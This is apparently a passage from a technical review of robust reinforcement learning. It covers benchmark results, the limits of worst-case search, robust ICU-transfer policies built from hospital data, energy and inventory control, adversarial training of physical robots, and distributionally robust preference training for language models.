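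Chen and colleagues then tested one kind of disturbance at a time on Hopper. Domain randomisation with SAC performed best under changed dynamics and under delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that distorts the robot's sensor readings, performed best under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions, which it was not designed to handle. ATLA-SA's lead may partly reflect longer training, since it trained for about five million steps and the ordinary version of its base algorithm trained for two million.

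Combined disturbances were much harder to handle than single ones. When several acted at once on Hopper and on an object-pushing task, ATLA-SA and the strongest method trained on fixed data both scored less than half of what they did without disturbances.

A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded about as often as the best safety-constrained method, which opened the drawer 99.6% of the time. But the domain-randomised policy exceeded the joint strain limit in every episode, while the safety-constrained method stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

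RobustRLlib reports averages over disturbances, which show how performance declines as conditions worsen but don't show worst-case performance. A method that performs well in 219 settings and very poorly in one would still rank highly.

### What a search for the worst case can miss

A search can disprove a claimed floor on return by finding one environment in which the policy does worse, but it can't prove one, because the lowest true return among the environments tested is only an upper bound on the worst case over the whole set. In every HalfCheetah run that searched a grid, the final search found the worst case at a friction of 3.61. That was apparently the highest value on the grid, but the uncertainty set extends to 4.0, so the real worst case may well lie between 3.61 and 4.0.

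A weak search overestimates every policy's robustness, but it may do so more for some policies than for others. A policy trained against the same grid that the test uses has an advantage over one whose failures happen to fall on the grid points.

Sampling noise, by contrast, can make the worst case look worse than it is. Zouitine and colleagues ran only five episodes per environment for each seed, so an environment's average return can fall below its true value by chance. Suppose a policy's true return is 2,000 in all 1,000 environments, and each average has a standard deviation of 100. The lowest average will typically be about 1,680, although no environment is worse than any other. Running fresh episodes in the environment with the lowest average would remove this bias.

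The number of parameters is a larger problem. RRLS can change 13 masses in the ant's body, but its standard tests vary at most three. Trying ten values for each of the 13 masses would make 10¹³ environments, which would take more than 300 years to test at 1,000 per second. Searches that follow the critic's gradient or evolve a population of candidates can handle more parameters than a grid, but they may stop at a local minimum.

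Robustness over one uncertainty set does not imply robustness over another. Zouitine and colleagues also trained policies against an opponent that blends its own actions into the robot's. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policy scored about 11,000 against that opponent. When friction and masses were altered instead, with no opponent, its worst-case score was −819, lower than the −546 of a policy with no robust training.

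## Studies with real data and physical systems

The simulator experiments tested policies only against disturbances that researchers had programmed. Some researchers instead fit a model to real records, such as hospital admissions, and simulate their policies inside it. Others train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical machine. Only the physical trials show what a policy does outside a model, and they are usually short and supervised.

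### Moving patients to intensive care early

Patients who deteriorate on a general ward and need an emergency transfer to intensive care tend to do badly. Doctors could move them earlier, but that takes up scarce beds. Hu, Chan and colleagues studied this trade-off using hospital records in *An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU*. They found that early transfers can reduce deaths and shorten stays, but their simulations showed that too many would crowd the unit.

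Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, asked which patients to move to intensive care if the estimates behind such simulations are slightly wrong. They used data from 174,632 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. An early-warning score, updated every six hours, places each patient at one of ten severity levels. For each level, the researchers counted how often patients moved to another level, recovered, died or "crashed" (needed an emergency transfer). These frequencies form the nominal model, a table of 130 probabilities.

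The policy decides every six hours whether to transfer a patient from the ward. Grand-Clément and colleagues chose the rewards themselves: 5,000 for recovering on the ward, about 3,800 for an early transfer, about 1,870 for a crash and 600 for a death on the ward. They prove that, under conditions their data satisfy, the best policy transfers every patient at or above some severity level, and that the robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one. In the fitted model, the nominal threshold was 6 and the robust threshold was 5. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 raises the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%.

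The robust policy transfers more patients because the uncertainty set covers only what happens on the ward. The worst case lowers the value of waiting but not of transfer, so early transfer is like the "safe" action in the first section's example. In the model, the risk of death is 0.09% after an early transfer and 47.6% after a crash, and the adversary can change neither figure. If the set also included uncertainty about the benefit of early transfer, the robust policy might transfer fewer patients.

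### Small errors and predicted deaths

Grand-Clément and colleagues then simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds. They compared random errors in the transition probabilities with worst-case errors from three uncertainty sets. Two of these sets link the errors at different severity levels through eight common factors, and the third is rectangular.

| Errors in the transition probabilities | Change in hospital mortality | Change in length of stay |
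|---|---|---|
| 20 random draws from the confidence intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3–1.0% on average |
| Worst case, narrowest factor set | Rises by 18–23% | Rises by up to 2.5% |
| Worst case, other two sets | Rises by 40–50% | Rises by up to 5% |

The narrowest set allows errors of about one in 10,000 in each probability, yet predicted deaths rise by about a fifth. Random checks don't reveal this because random errors partly cancel, whereas the adversary chooses errors that all increase predicted deaths. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that worst-case values inside the confidence intervals are as likely as the nominal ones. That claim is too strong, because errors that are nearly all harmful are much less likely than a mixture of harmful and helpful ones. They themselves consider the rectangular set's worst case implausible, because it lowers every recovery rate and raises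 every death rate at once.

The worst-case figures are also approximate. The adversary minimised the single patient's reward, not the hospital's survival rate, so another table in the same set could produce more deaths. But some of the worst-case tables contain probabilities outside the confidence intervals, including five of the 130 in one table from the narrowest set.

Mortality rose under every threshold, so these results are better evidence of how fragile the forecast is than of how many deaths a robust policy would prevent. Goyal and Grand-Clement had found a similar pattern in a numerical example. The nominal policy returned 100 under the nominal model and 85.46 in the worst case over a rectangular set, and the robust policy raised the worst-case return only to 86.62.

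Whether robustness leads to moving more or fewer patients also depends on what the designer wants to protect. A hospital that wants the lowest mortality with average intensive-care occupancy no higher than 72% would choose threshold 5 under the nominal model, but occupancy would reach 74.0% in the worst case. To stay within the limit even then, it would have to choose threshold 6, which has a worst-case average occupancy of 71.9%. The robust choice therefore moves fewer patients than the nominal one, although robustness led to moving more in the single-patient model based on the same data.

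Confidence intervals for the transition probabilities account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the model's structure. Ward mortality was 1.93% in the simulated hospital and 2.2% in the records. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested one structural change, making patients queue when the unit was full instead of discharging someone else early, and reached similar conclusions. They compared the policies only in simulation.

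### Energy storage and stock control

*InFlow* (2026) measures the cost and benefit of caution in seasonal energy storage. It compares a planner that uses the entropic risk measure, where a higher risk parameter penalises the adversary less, with a policy that minimises average cost. The test simulated 9,000 years of operation from the calibrated model, so it shows what caution costs when the model is right.

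| Risk parameter | Average yearly cost | Average over the worst tenth of years | Average over the other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.2% | −4.2% | +3.4% |
| 5 | +4.6% | −11.2% | +16% |

The last column follows from the other two. At the higher setting, the operator pays about 16% more in ordinary years and about 11% less in the worst tenth of years. As in the linear control problems, the first part of the protection adds little cost and the rest adds much more.

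Two inventory studies used artificial demand. In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ordinary learning earned more than robust learning when demand changed little from training, and less when it changed a lot. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) compared robust controllers with each other. Its conventional controller used a Wasserstein set, which is defined by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Learning the shape of the set from the task cut average cost by 50.8%, so a poorly shaped set can account for much of the performance apparently lost to robustness.

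Tests that replay past events come closer to observed outcomes. *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming with Hidden Semi-Markov Stochastic Models* (2017) tested battery policies on historical electricity prices. In one severe case, wind power fell to zero at peak hours. A policy planned with a simple statistical model ran out of stored energy, while one planned with a richer model had stored extra early in the day. Neither policy used a max-min objective, so the protection came from a better nominal model. Replay works here if the battery is too small to affect prices. It would not work for the hospital, because moving a patient changes what happens next.

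### Adversarial training on a humanoid robot

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training with domain randomisation on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The adversary could distort the robot's sensor readings, map of the ground, actions and motor strength. It was penalised for every step at which it attacked, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable, such as the start of a staircase. Domain randomisation varied the same quantities within the same limits, so the two methods differed mainly in how they chose the disturbances.

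The researchers trained both policies in simulation and then ran each one 20 times on five kinds of real terrain.

| Terrain | Successes with domain randomisation | Successes with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Adversarial training succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and domain randomisation in 64, a gap too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. The evidence from individual terrains is weaker. Two equally good policies would show a gap as large as the one on gravel about a quarter of the time. Repeating trials with the same policies also doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained them.

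This robustness did not visibly worsen performance in normal conditions. In simulation without disturbances, the adversarially trained policy followed speed commands slightly more accurately, with an average error of 0.195 m/s against 0.206. But training against an adversary that attacked at every step produced an overcautious policy, which did worse than domain randomisation without disturbances. The adversary's penalty for attacking therefore needs tuning. Performance improved as Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1, then fell as they raised it to 10.

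A smaller hardware comparison gave a similar result. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) trained a robot arm to grasp objects, treating each object as an environment. The uncertainty set was a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of training objects. In three hardware tests, the robust method had success rates of 95% to 97.5%, compared with 90% each time for domain randomisation.

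### Finding a physical robot's weak points

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in real underground environments, and rarely failed in practice. The attacker could issue awkward speed commands and add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its tilt. These attacks made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, though it stayed upright when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. The robot's own estimator had errors of almost 3 degrees during indoor walking, so the attack was within a realistic range.

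Shi and colleagues then continued the controller's training in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. Afterwards, the real robot withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average speed error in simulation changed by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain, so they measured almost no loss of performance from the extra robustness.

They also showed that a weak search can miss serious failures. On a simpler simulated controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary toppled the robot every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics who tried for five minutes each, only three made the robot fall. The result also depended on the adversary's goal, since an adversary that simply minimised the controller's reward made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall.

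### How much randomisation a real machine needs

Hardware tests also show a trade-off in how widely to vary the training environments. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), a racing drone flew better as simulator randomisation fell from 30% to 10%, but at 0% it missed the gates. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10% to 20% for a small drone, and reports that much larger ranges significantly degraded control.

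*Crazyflow* (2026) reports that a drone policy trained without randomisation still followed its path closely in most tests on altered drones, including one that carried about 25% extra weight. By contrast, in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as well as the other policies in simulation, but caused strong vibrations and immediate falls on the real robot. How much robustness a policy needs probably depends on how accurately the simulator models the machine.

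Domain randomisation averages over environments, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy will respect a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty wherever differently randomised simulators disagree about the next state, which steers the policy away from situations that the simulators predict poorly. The paper proves that the real system will stay within its limit on expected cost if the penalty is large enough, and reports that the method respected the limits on two real robots. But the required penalty depends on how far the simulator is from reality, which nobody can measure without data from the real system.

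### Language models

Some researchers now apply worst-case training to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The transitions are known exactly, since each step adds the chosen token to the text so far. It is uncertain which prompts users will send and which answers they will prefer, so the uncertainty set contains distributions of prompts or preferences near those in the training data.

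*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on pairs of ranked answers and reports that its two algorithms work well when preferences shift. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses KL and chi-squared sets over stretches of text and compares five training methods on shifted mathematics and coding benchmarks. Both papers test real models, but researchers chose the shifts, so the results don't show how the models respond to changes among actual users.

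### Observed outcomes after deployment

Evidence from routine use is much scarcer. None of the hospital, energy or inventory results comes from an organisation that ran a robust policy and recorded the outcomes. Among the robot studies, the bicycle project comes closest to routine use. It made 79 trail runs over four days and recorded how far the robot rode before each fall, but its policy used domain randomisation, not a max-min objective.

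Such evidence would also be expensive to collect. A standard trial would need about 21,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ward mortality from 2.0% to 2.4%, which is about the size of the smallest worst-case effect in the intensive-care study. Even then, it would compare the policies only under the conditions that occurred during the trial.
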